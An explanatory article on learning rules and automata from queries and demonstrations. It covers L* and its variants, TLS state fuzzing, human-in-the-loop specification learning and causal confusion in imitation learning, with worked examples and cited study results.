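The answer matches the teacher's classification of the counterexample when no steps are replaced and the hypothesis's incorrect classification when all of them are, so it must change somewhere in between. Here it changes at the fifth step, where the hypothesis treats "water" as equivalent to the empty history, although the continuation "charger" distinguishes them. The learner can find such a change by binary search, using about log₂ m questions for a counterexample of length m.

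In this version the learner adds only the continuation "charger" as a new column of the table. The table then fails the closedness test because the row for "water" matches no upper row, and later fails again because the row for "water, charger" matches none. The final table contains the same 17 traces as before. The original version would add all six non-empty beginnings of the counterexample as upper rows, and its table would contain 37 traces.

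### How many questions it takes

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton, k the number of kinds of step and m the length of the longest counterexample. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)* (2017) gives the bounds for Rivest and Schapire's version as at most n equivalence queries and

n²(1 + k) + n log₂ m

membership queries. The first term covers a table with up to n columns and n(1 + k) rows, and the second covers the search through the counterexamples. For a ten-state rule with five kinds of tile and counterexamples of up to 100 steps, the bound is about 670 membership queries.

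A teacher who gives long counterexamples increases the number of questions only slowly, because m appears inside a logarithm. If she always gives a shortest counterexample, the total is polynomial in the size of the automaton alone.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, an algorithm that matches the best known growth rate without a table. L# stores every answer in a tree of histories. Two histories are "apart" if the learner has tried the same continuation after both and seen different results. The learner keeps a set of histories that are all apart from one another, so each must lead to a different state. It then compares each one-step extension of these histories with the histories in the set.

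Suppose the learner knows that trying a charger gives different answers in the dry and wet states. If it tries a charger after a new history, the answer can match at most one of them, so the learner can rule out at least one of the two states for that history. Each such question eliminates at least one of at most n candidate states, and there are about kn extensions to place, which gives the kn² in the bound.

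### What each kind of question contributes

Suppose a rule accepts exactly one trace, a six-step sequence over four colours, like a password. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible six-step sequences, but the automaton needs only eight states, one for each number of correct steps so far, from zero to six, and one for failure.

A learner with only membership queries has to guess sequences. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, analyses such cases by imagining an adversary who answers no as long as at least two candidates remain. Each question then eliminates at most one sequence, so the learner needs 4,095 questions in the worst case, or 4,096 if the rule might also accept nothing at all. Each extra step in the password multiplies the number of possible sequences by four but adds only one state to the automaton. The number of questions therefore can't be bounded by a polynomial in the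 number of states, even if the learner knows how many states there are.

One equivalence query is enough to reveal the password. L* first queries the empty trace and the four single-step traces. The teacher rejects them all, so the first hypothesis accepts nothing. That hypothesis is wrong only about the password, so the teacher must return the password as the counterexample. Rivest and Schapire's version of L* then needs at most about 340 membership queries to complete the automaton.

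Equivalence queries alone would eventually find any automaton, because the learner could propose every automaton in order of size. But Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that no learner using only these queries can find every automaton in polynomial time. She constructed families of rules for which every reasonably small hypothesis has an uninformative counterexample. Nearly all the rules in the family disagree with the hypothesis about that trace, so seeing it eliminates only a tiny fraction of them. The password rules wouldn't work for this proof, because the only counterexample to the hypothesis that accepts nothing is the password itself. Unlike the hardness results for fixed samples, this result doesn't assume that P ≠ NP.

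The number of equivalence queries needed depends on what the learner may propose. If a learner could propose the majority vote of all remaining candidates, every counterexample would eliminate at least half of them, and 12 queries would be enough for any set of 4,096 candidate rules. In Angluin's families, however, no small automaton can express the majority vote.

L* avoids this problem because it can use membership queries to find the exact step at which its hypothesis went wrong, whichever counterexample the teacher chooses.

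### Replacing the equivalence query with tests

An equivalence query covers infinitely many traces, and few teachers could answer one reliably. Learners usually test the hypothesis on many traces instead and treat any disagreement as a counterexample. If they find none, they stop.

The traces can be random. Angluin showed that this gives a probably approximately correct result: with probability at least 1 − δ, the final rule misclassifies at most a fraction ε of traces from the distribution used for testing. It is enough for the i-th hypothesis to pass

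(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

tests, rounded up. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, this means 369 tests for the first hypothesis and 439 for the second.

The guarantee depends on the distribution from which the test traces are drawn. Suppose one random trace in a thousand has the robot charging while wet. The first hypothesis, which accepts everything, is wrong about only 0.1% of traces, well within the 1% allowed. It has a 69% chance of passing all 369 tests, and the learner would then return a rule that permits charging while wet, which the teacher forbids.

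Conformance testing chooses the traces systematically. The best-known version, Tsun Chow's W-method, guarantees that the hypothesis is correct if the true automaton has at most d more states than the hypothesis. Each test has three parts:

1. a trace that reaches a state of the hypothesis, alone or with one more step
2. any sequence of up to d further steps
3. an ending that helps to tell the states apart

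For the three-state automaton in the table, allowing for two extra states takes up to 10 × 13 × 2 = 260 tests. Allowing for ten extra states takes up to about 1.8 million, because each extra state roughly triples the number. As in the password problem, a hidden state may be reachable only by one particular sequence.

For large systems, testing a hypothesis is often harder than building the table. *State Identification for Labeled Transition Systems with Inputs and Outputs* (2019) describes how researchers learned a model with over 10,000 states for the Engine Status Manager, an industrial program. As the hypotheses grew, random walks and the W-method could no longer find counterexamples, though the hypotheses were still wrong.

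### Learning a model of security software

*Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (de Ruiter and Poll, 2015) applied a modified L* to programs that implement TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The learner sent each server sequences of messages, usually drawn from eight kinds, and recorded the replies. The learned models are Mealy machines whose outputs are the server's replies. An improved W-method, which allowed for two extra states, replaced the equivalence queries.

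| Server software | States | Membership queries | Test sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 minutes |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 minutes |
| Java Secure Socket Extension 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 584 | 2,458 | 41 minutes |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8 hours 16 minutes |

The count for GnuTLS 3.3.12 is what we'd expect from an observation table. With seven states and eight messages, the table has 1 + 7 × 8 = 57 rows, and with one column per message it has 456 cells. The tests took about three times as many sequences as the table.

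Once a sequence of messages makes the server close the connection, its later replies are always the same, so the improved W-method doesn't test longer versions of that sequence. With a larger set of messages, this cut the tests for GnuTLS 3.3.12 from 68,578 to 4,126. It didn't help with RSA BSAFE for C, which leaves the connection open at the end of the protocol.

The models exposed new security flaws in three of the nine implementations. GnuTLS 3.3.8 had several states that the protocol doesn't call for. The learner reached them by sending a heartbeat request, a message that checks whether the connection is alive, before the connection was fully set up. This erased the server's record of earlier messages, which it needs to detect tampering. The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.3.9, and the extra states are absent from the model of 3.3.12. The Java implementation had a second route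 to exchanging data, on which the server accepted unencrypted messages.

L* found these states without a list of suspected flaws, because they responded differently to some continuation. But de Ruiter and Poll point out that their method would miss a deliberate backdoor that opens only after someone sends a particular message 100 times. Tests that allow for two extra states don't repeat the message that many times.

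Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, tried the same approach on live servers that they didn't control. They used a newer learning algorithm called TTT and tested each hypothesis with 42,000 random sequences per state and some chosen ones. Learning finished for 1,285 (22%) of the 5,851 domains that offered TLS. Including 19 partial runs, they obtained 1,304 models with 4 to 39 states. Among other things, they found a flaw on 11 domains that let an attacker interfere with connection setup unnoticed.

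Live servers don't always answer consistently, because replies may arrive late and one address may lead to several machines with different software. When a reply contradicted an earlier one, Maehren and colleagues repeated the sequence seven times and kept the most common answer. They also stored previous answers and skipped sequences that couldn't reveal anything new. On a local copy of OpenSSL, this reduced the connections needed for the smallest set of messages from 140,707 to 2,447. They acknowledge that the resulting model is always a hypothesis and may not match the server exactly.

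Even with these problems, a server is a much easier teacher than a person. It can return to its starting state on command and answer thousands of questions, whereas a person gets tired and makes mistakes. Its replies are also the behaviour the learner wants to model, so even a reply its programmers didn't intend is correct. But if the teacher on the tile floor gives a verdict she didn't intend, L* will build an automaton for the wrong rule.

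## Asking questions that a person can answer

L* needs a teacher who can judge any single run and tell whether a whole automaton is right. People are poor at checking whole automata, and they sometimes misjudge single runs. Several newer methods therefore avoid asking people to check an automaton and try to ask as few questions as possible.

### How well people check rules and runs

Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) tested whether people can check a formal rule. They showed 62 participants starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, each with a rule for the blue team's moves. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTLf that handles measured quantities and time limits. Participants had to decide whether each rule was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win), whether some plan that obeyed it could lose, or whether no plan could obey it. They were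 right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid rules correctly, but they also usually approved rules that allowed blue to lose. A teacher with this bias would approve a faulty automaton, and L* would then stop and return it. Her confidence wouldn't reveal the mistake, because participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

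Working out what somebody else's rule implies on a map is probably harder than recognising one's own rule. But even people who know the notation can misread a rule. The participants in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) had all studied or worked with linear temporal logic, and they still misread "eventually" and "until". Some overlooked an operator or assumed one that wasn't there.

The evidence on how well people judge single runs is weaker. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Ameesh Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) states that people are relatively bad at it. (The table-setting study was by a different Shah.) The older studies it cites include comparisons of rating scales with side-by-side choices, one of them about medical images, so they are only indirect evidence about judging a robot's runs.

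### Questions that separate two candidates

Roy and Huang designed their learner for a teacher who can label runs but can't read formulas. It works as follows.

1. Ask the teacher to label ten initial traces.
2. List every LTLf formula up to a given size that fits the labels. These formulas are the version space. Take a smallest one as the current hypothesis.
3. Pick another formula from the version space as a rival.
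4. Search for a distinguishing trace, which one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. If there isn't one, the formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking the teacher anything.
5. If there is one, ask the teacher to label it, and delete every formula that disagrees with her. If that includes the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no rival is left.

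The learner starts with small formulas and adds larger ones after it has dealt with the smaller ones.

Suppose the teacher on the tile floor has already labelled the four traces from the earlier example, where "water → next dryer" and "water → eventually dryer" tied. To keep the example short, let the version space contain only those two formulas, both again with "always" in front, and her true rule.

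| Candidate | water, floor, dryer | floor, water | water |
|---|---|---|---|
| water → next dryer | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| G(water → next dryer) | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| water → eventually dryer | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| G(water → eventually dryer) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| After water, no charger until a dryer | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The learner compares the two smallest formulas and asks about "water, floor, dryer". The teacher accepts it, which removes both formulas that contain "next". The learner then compares "water → eventually dryer" with its "always" version and asks about "floor, water". The teacher accepts this too, since a wet robot may stop for the day. After the last comparison, the learner asks about the one-step trace "water". The teacher accepts it, which leaves only her own rule.

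Asking about "water" first would have left only one candidate, but only because she accepts it. If she had rejected it, four of the five candidates would have remained. Roy and Huang therefore also tried choosing the rival whose distinguishing trace splits the version space most evenly, so that either answer rules out a good share of the candidates.

To find a distinguishing trace, the program reads possible traces one step at a time and rewrites each formula as a condition on the rest of the trace. After a dryer, for example, "eventually dryer" becomes "true", and after any other tile it stays the same. The program checks shorter traces first, so it returns one of the shortest distinguishing traces. Short traces are presumably the easiest for a person to judge.

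### How many questions it takes

Let N be the number of rules in the candidate class, counting equivalent formulas as one rule. Roy and Huang prove that if the class contains the teacher's rule, and the search always finds a distinguishing trace when one exists, then the learner asks at most

N − 1

questions after the initial labels and ends with a rule equivalent to hers. Each answer contradicts either the hypothesis or the rival, so it removes at least one rule and everything equivalent to it. Correct answers never remove the teacher's rule. If she labels only runs that are possible in a given environment, N counts only the rules that differ on some such run, and the result is correct for that environment.

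The tests covered 36 target rules. For 20 of these, any sequence of events could serve as a question. The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments, including Taxi and an office with coffee, mail and plants. With five random starts for each target, the learner found a correct rule in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence was allowed and 12.5 in the environments. Both averages include the ten initial labels.

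These numbers are far below the theorem's bound because one label usually removes many rules. For the largest targets on free traces, which had size 7, the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas and needed 20.9 labels on average. If each label halved the remaining candidates, narrowing 5.1 million to one would take about 22 labels. We can write the teacher's rule as G((¬dryer U charger) → ¬water), which has size 6 in Roy and Huang's measure, where a negated proposition counts as one part. Targets of that size on free traces took 18.6 labels on average.

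The learner reached this accuracy only when it compared its hypothesis with every rival. A quicker version stopped as soon as the three highest-ranked rivals led to no question. Depending on how it ranked the rivals, that version found the right rule in 64 to 100 of 100 runs on free traces, but in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. The top three rivals were often all equivalent to the hypothesis, so the learner stopped while real alternatives remained. The shortcut saved at most about four questions per run, so there is little reason to use it, even though checking every rival takes more computing time.

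The method has two limits. Roy and Huang set the maximum formula size to one more than the target's size, but an observer wouldn't know the target's size. In one run, raising the maximum to 9 increased the number of formulas to over 31 million, and the run took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

The teacher was also a program that always gave the correct label. A single wrong label permanently removes the true rule from the version space. If a person had an independent 5% chance of mislabelling each trace, the chance of getting all 16 labels right would be 44%. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and noisy labels to future work.

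### Why random tests missed the mistakes

Random tests may catch a wrong rule, and they can also replace the equivalence queries of L*. If the final rule passes P tests, then with confidence 1 − δ it is wrong about at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of runs drawn in the same way as the tests. For 60 tests and 95% confidence, this fraction is 5%.

Roy and Huang applied the test to the incorrect rules that the quicker version had returned. Sixty tests exposed all 44 of them on free traces but only 3 of 135 in the environments.

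The bound was still correct. Roy and Huang estimated that each undetected rule was wrong about at most 0.2% of random runs, far below the permitted 5%. A rule with an error of 0.2% has an 89% chance of passing 60 tests. Catching it with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 tests, more than anyone is likely to label.

The simulated agent took random actions for about ten steps on average, so it would seldom fetch the coffee and then reach the office. Rules that differ only on such sequences therefore agree on nearly all random runs. But a robot trying to do its job performs those sequences all day, so an error that affects one random run in 500 could affect most of its working runs.

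### Hints and descriptions in plain language

A label shows that a run is unacceptable but not why. Roy and Huang therefore let the learner ask for hints as well. It can ask what type of thing is wrong, such as whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. It can also ask the teacher to state a requirement, which another program then translates into a formula.

The learner can use a hint to rank rivals, putting those that match it first, or to prune the search, considering only matching formulas unless none of them fits the labels. The table gives the results when the learner compared all rivals.

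| Hint | Use | Free traces: success, average labels | Environments: success, average labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100%, 16.2 | 100%, 12.5 |
| Correct type | Ranking | 100%, 16.0 | 100%, 12.4 |
| Correct type | Pruning | 100%, 14.6 | 100%, 10.5 |
| Wrong type | Ranking | 100%, 15.7 | 100%, 12.6 |
| Wrong type | Pruning | 74%, 13.7 | 54%, 8.8 |
| Wrong requirement | Pruning | 58%, 15.1 | Not reported |

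Pruning with a correct hint saves about two questions, but pruning with a wrong one can make the learner return a wrong formula in nearly half of the runs. Some of these failures are harmless. In one example, the returned formula differed from the target only on the empty trace.

The teacher on the tile floor could easily give a harmful hint. She might say that the robot has to dry off after getting wet, which a translator would probably turn into G(water → eventually dryer). As before, that formula wrongly rejects a wet robot that stops for the day. After pruning, every remaining candidate rejects the trace "water". Since they all classify it the same way, the learner never asks her about it, though her answer would have exposed the bad hint. Only a lucky trace in the initial sample could still expose it.

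A description can also supply the candidates. LTLTalk, a system that Ivan Gavran, Eva Darulova and Rupak Majumdar published in 2020, starts from one example run and the user's description of the task in English. It proposes a small set of formulas and asks the user about runs that distinguish them. Roy and Huang point out that this set may not contain the intended rule, in which case no answers can lead to it.

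*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou et al., 2026) uses a language model to propose candidate formalizations. Its system, ARTEMIS, first has the model rewrite a requirement in a restricted form of English that corresponds exactly to temporal logic. For example, the model could rewrite "exceeding sensor limits" as "upon limit", which applies only the first time a reading goes over the limit, or as "whenever limit", which applies every time. The user then accepts or rejects runs that distinguish the candidates.

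ARTEMIS makes these questions easier by splitting the requirement into parts and asking about one part at a time, so each run involves fewer facts. It also picks runs that eliminate about half of the candidates whichever answer the user gives. LTLTalk may need n − 1 answers to choose among n candidates, while the number ARTEMIS needs grows with the logarithm of n. With 1,000 candidates, LTLTalk may need 999 answers and ARTEMIS about ten. Mendoza and colleagues report that ARTEMIS took 2.5 times less checking effort on average than earlier methods on requirements with more than ten candidates each, drawn from fields such as aeronautics and health care.

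### Asking which of two runs is better

Shah and colleagues replace some labels with preference queries, in which the teacher says which of two runs she prefers. She may also call them equally good or decline to compare them. To connect her answers to a rule, they assume that she never ranks an unacceptable run level with or above an acceptable one. Writing x ⪯ y when she considers y at least as good as x, and φ(x) for 1 if the rule accepts x and 0 if it doesn't, her preferences respect the rule when

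x ⪯ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

One comparison can separate two rules if each accepts a run that the other rejects. Suppose one candidate rule requires a dryer before every charge, and another forbids water. The observer asks the teacher to compare "water, dryer, charger", which only the dryer rule accepts, with "floor, charger", which only the no-water rule accepts.

- If she prefers "floor, charger", the dryer rule is wrong.
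- If she prefers "water, dryer, charger", the rule against water is wrong.
- If she finds them equally good, both rules are wrong.
- If she declines to compare them, the observer learns nothing.

The guarantee fails when one rule is narrower than the other, as with rules A and B from earlier, which differ only in that B forbids charging while wet. The teacher will probably prefer "water, dryer, charger" to "water, charger", but this might be because the second is forbidden or because it is merely slow. She will also prefer charging wet to driving into lava, which again fits both rules. Only an unexpected answer, such as that charging wet is as bad as driving into lava, would show which rule she has in mind. Her preferences rank the runs but don't show which ones are acceptable. The rule that accepts every run is consistent with any preferences, so comparisons alone can never single out her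 rule, and the learner still needs some labels.

Shah and colleagues' learner takes into account how much effort each kind of question requires. At each turn it proposes one label and one comparison, estimates how many candidates each would eliminate, and chooses between them partly by how useful each kind has been so far. They tested it on the tile world, where the robot already had rules for avoiding lava and reaching a charger and had to learn the rule about getting wet. As they increased the effort assigned to labels, the learner asked for fewer, and it asked an average of 2.03 extra comparisons for each label it avoided. Replacing labels with comparisons is therefore worthwhile if people find a label more than about twice as much effort as a comparison.

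The number of comparisons needed to save one label depends heavily on the rule. The researchers also tested a standard set of seven small automata, with preferences they had designed by hand. When a label was treated as eight times as burdensome as a comparison, one automaton took 4.2 labels instead of 11.4 and needed 9.1 comparisons, or about 1.3 per label saved. Another took 6.8 labels instead of 16.6 but needed 84.3 comparisons, or about 8.6 per label saved.

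Comparisons also reveal some mistakes. If the teacher prefers run a to b, b to c and c to a, at least one answer must be wrong. The learner can find the conflicting answers and drop them or ask her to correct them. In these experiments, however, a program gave all the answers. The same program also answered the learner's equivalence queries, giving a counterexample whenever the automaton was wrong.

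Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replace membership queries with preference queries, which ask the teacher to compare two traces. Their algorithm, REMAP, fills the L* table with unknowns instead of 1s and 0s. When the teacher judges two traces equally good, REMAP gives them the same unknown, and it can build an automaton once it has determined which entries match. It gets the actual values from equivalence queries, since each counterexample comes with its correct value. REMAP provably finds the smallest correct automaton with a polynomial number of queries.

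REMAP can also learn several grades of outcome, such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. But the teacher has to call two runs equally good whenever they have the same grade. If the only grades are acceptable and unacceptable, she has to rate a short route and a clumsy one as equal when both obey her rule, which would feel unnatural to people. She must also either answer equivalence queries or label enough random traces to replace them.

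### Letting a language model answer

If people can answer only a few questions, a language model could answer the rest from a written description of the task. In _L*LM_, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) tried this on the tile world, combining the model's answers with two demonstrations. The prompt stated the rules in English, and the learner asked about sequences of colours one at a time, checking whether each was acceptable. The model could reason freely but had to finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". When the researchers instead asked a model to write out the automaton directly, the automaton's structure seemed random.

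The labels go into DISS, the earlier method that infers rejected runs from the detours in a demonstration. The demonstrations can therefore fill gaps in the description, and the description can rule out automata that the demonstrations allow.

The learner needed both the language model and the demonstrations. Without the language model, it never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one within the allowed number of rounds. Even when the prompt contained all the rules, it still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. Many runs ended with exactly the right automaton, and others ended with one that was nearly indistinguishable from it on that floor.

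A wrong answer from the model becomes a label that the automaton has to fit. The learner then adds states for a distinction that nobody intended, and the automaton classifies other traces wrongly too. When the model couldn't answer "unsure", it often wrote in its reasoning that it didn't know and then made up an answer. Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results.

How the learner chose its questions also affected how much harm the errors did. One version used L*, which asks about every trace it needs for its table, including many that hardly matter. L* can't handle "unsure", so the researchers had it treat that answer as "no". The other version found two small automata that fitted the labels and asked only about a trace on which they disagreed, much as Roy and Huang's learner does with formulas. This version did at least as well throughout. Its advantage was greatest when the researchers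 left the rule about drying off out of the prompt or didn't allow "unsure".

In a sample conversation in the paper, the model checked only one of the three rules for each sequence before answering. All its answers in the sample were correct, but the same shortcut would wrongly accept "charger, water, charger" because it contains a charger. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, from 2023, and current models would probably make far fewer such mistakes. But even a better model can't supply a rule that the description leaves out unless common sense suggests it. Common sense might well suggest drying a wet robot before charging it, but it would be misleading where the teacher's rule is unusual.

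### Asking for a particular demonstration

The observer can also ask for another demonstration instead of a verdict, and say what the demonstration should clear up. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests this with a robot arm that carries a cup across a table. The robot learns numerical weights rather than a formal rule. The weights apply to four features: how upright the cup is, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and from a person.

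The method first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup is always upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot compares each feature's variation with what it would expect if the person were controlling that feature and what it would expect if she weren't. It then names the feature she has probably neglected, for example by saying it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the two sets, it uses the new demonstrations for the feature it named and the old ones for the others.

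Twelve people guided a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations with no explanation, showed the route it would currently take, or named the feature. With the range of possible rewards scaled to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 with no explanation and by 0.016 after the robot showed its route. People who had watched the route often misidentified the problem.

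Much of this gain came from weighting the demonstrations correctly. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, the reward got worse even after the robot had named the feature. When they applied the correct weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation helped mainly by indicating what the person would attend to. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it. Participants had also heard beforehand that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one, so the study doesn't show how well such requests distinguish a feature the person neglected from one the person doesn't care about.

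An observer on the tile floor could make the same kind of request. If the log has no run in which the robot was wet and near a charger, he can tell the teacher that he is unsure about charging while wet and ask her to start on a water tile. If she drives straight to the charger, he knows that she allows charging while wet. If she goes by way of the dryer, she may be following a rule, saving time or doing what she always does, and he would learn more by asking for her verdict on "water, charger".

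## Testing whether the rule belongs to the person

Suppose a teacher steers a robot across a room with a table in the middle. In all 12 demonstrations, the robot passes to the left of the table. Every run satisfies the rule "keep left of the table", but something other than a rule could have produced the pattern.

A teacher who has the rule passes left every time. If an indifferent person would pass left half the time, the probability that they pass left in 12 runs in a row is (1/2)¹², so the evidence favours the rule by 4,096 to 1. If the left route is shorter and an indifferent person would take it 90% of the time anyway, the probability is 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and the evidence favours the rule by only about 3.5 to 1.

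An observer who gave the rule a 5% chance beforehand would end up 99.5% sure of it in the first case and 16% sure in the second. The demonstrations are the same in both, so the difference comes only from what he assumes about an indifferent person. He can check that assumption by having a few people with no rule in mind steer the robot across the same room.

### Five other explanations

The first explanation to check is that the person took the easiest route, and a map is often enough to check it. If the runs follow the shortest path, they are weak evidence for any rule. Making the other side easier tests this explanation. Lengthening the left route in stages also helps, because someone who merely prefers the left should switch once the detour is long enough.

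Habit is harder to detect. The teacher may have picked a side at random on the first run and stuck to it. If so, she made one choice instead of 12, so the probability of 12 left runs is 1/2, and the evidence favours the rule over the habit by only 2 to 1. More demonstrations of the same kind won't change that. A habit may be visible where the rule would have no purpose, for example if she also passes to the left of an empty box. People also break habits without trying to correct themselves. We can test for this by showing her a run that passes on the right and asking whether she would accept it.

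Coincidence is a serious possibility when the observer has looked at many patterns, as in invariant mining. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025), a study of how people arrange objects, checked an average of about 49,000 formulas against each person's demonstrations. If 49,000 patterns each had a 1 in 4,096 chance of fitting all 12 runs by chance, about 12 would fit. Odds of 4,096 to 1 are therefore strong evidence only for a pattern that the observer had in mind beforehand. The observer can expose a coincidence by writing the rule down and then collecting new runs. Ten more would probably eliminate all 12 coincidental patterns.

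A fact that the observer didn't record can also produce the pattern. Perhaps a cable lies on the floor to the right of the table, and the log doesn't include cables. The teacher's rule is "don't drive over cables", but the observer attributes a different one to her. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a learner copies a simulated robot crossing a windy maze. The learner can't see which way the robot is facing and has only a compass reading, which the wind disturbs. Learners that rely on the compass turn into walls when the wind changes direction.

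An unrecorded fact typically shows up when the pattern breaks after something apparently irrelevant changes. The observer can provoke this by repeating the task in another room or rearranging the furniture. He can also ask the teacher what she was paying attention to. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) had teachers attach markers to the objects that mattered and explain their actions aloud. In their example, a robot watches someone pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Without the markers and explanations, the robot may learn to go to a spot beside the bowl and then fail when somebody removes the bowl.

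Finally, the teacher may not be doing what she means to do. A control stick that pulls to the left makes her seem to follow a rule she doesn't intend, and a single slip to the right can hide her real rule. Mistakes are often followed by corrections, such as a sudden change of direction or a fresh start. The observer can replay a run and ask her whether she is happy with it, or give her a different control stick.

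### Moving the table

The observer now moves the table so that the right-hand route is shorter. A search through the candidate rules can identify missing experiments like this one, because the explanations no longer all predict the same behaviour.

| Explanation | Probability of the 12 left runs | After the table moves | Her verdict on a run to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep left" rule | 1 | Left | Rejects |
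| Easiest route | 0.28 | Right, about 90% of the time | Accepts |
| Habit | 0.5 | Left, at least at first | Accepts |
| Coincidence | 0.0002 | Either side | Accepts |
| Cable on the right | 1 | Left, while the cable is there | Rejects, while the cable is there |
| Stick that pulls left | About 1 | Left, until someone repairs it | Accepts |

One run in which she passes on the left after the move favours the rule over the easiest-route explanation by 10 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the 12 original runs provided together. Three such runs favour it by 1,000 to 1. If she passes on the right instead, either she doesn't have the rule or she has made a mistake, and a replay should show which.

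Moving the table doesn't distinguish the rule from the habit, the cable or the faulty stick. Her verdict on a right-hand run distinguishes it from the habit and the stick, but not from the cable, so the observer also has to clear the floor on the right, or use another room, and then ask her again.

Some imitation-learning methods automate part of this work. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state of each run, uses the results to find observations that could mislead the learner, and hides those observations from it. It doesn't need to query the demonstrator.

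### The brake light

In imitation learning, which trains machines to copy a person's actions, causal confusion occurs when a learner attributes those actions to the wrong cue. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which a neural network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake only when the light is on, so it drives badly, although it predicted the driver's actions well. "When the light is on, the driver is braking" was true throughout the demonstrations, and an invariant miner would have reported it too.

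De Haan and colleagues used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Each task had one version that showed the learner the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen, and one that didn't. Networks of the same design learned from the same demonstrations in both versions, and all of them predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted them better. But when the networks controlled the tasks themselves, those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them.

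Testing a rule on held-out demonstrations therefore can't expose this kind of error, because the false cue is as reliable in those demonstrations as in the rest. The observer has to break the link between the cue and the action, as he did by moving the table.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of the observed facts. To find the right subset, they either asked an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions, or let the network act on various subsets and compared the rewards it earned. Comparing rewards identified the right facts in the control tasks within tens of attempts and restored most of the lost performance in the games. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the games. An observer trying to learn someone's intention rarely has rewards to compare, so he will usually have to ask.

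In a more recent approach, *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked where demonstrators looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving, then trained networks to concentrate on the same parts of the image. The method's improvement over plain copying was about 2.8 times that of the next best method in the games and 1.8 times in the driving. It assumes that demonstrators don't look at misleading cues, which the researchers acknowledge isn't always true. In the room with the table, eye tracking might show that the teacher keeps glancing at the cable.

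Current robot models still learn false cues. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested several by recombining instructions and layouts that had always appeared together. One model, GR00T-N1.6, followed every instruction about position but only 5% of those about colour, where guessing would have scored 50%. It had learned to respond to the word "red" with a particular movement, such as moving down, regardless of where the red object was.

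*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar fault on a real robot. The robot had to pull a book out horizontally unless another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to go with a white background, and the robot often used the background as its cue. It succeeded in 44% of attempts, and in 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations to weaken this link.

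### Showing the rule to the person

The observer could also show the teacher his rule and ask whether it is hers. But if people often approve wrong rules, her approval is weak evidence.

Participants in Siu and colleagues' study each judged 30 cases, and they were right 45% of the time. The researchers suspect that many participants stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of checking every plan the rule allowed. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic rules as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on people.

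Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make people check more carefully. Their 55 participants each judged ten pairs of a rule and a map as "valid" or "invalid". One group answered directly. The other two first had to draw routes that obeyed the rule, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". One of these two groups was also told whether each route obeyed the rule.

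| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant. Drawing routes may even have focused people on a few routes when they needed to consider all of them. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to obey. One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine the robot was trying to lose and check whether the rule would stop it.

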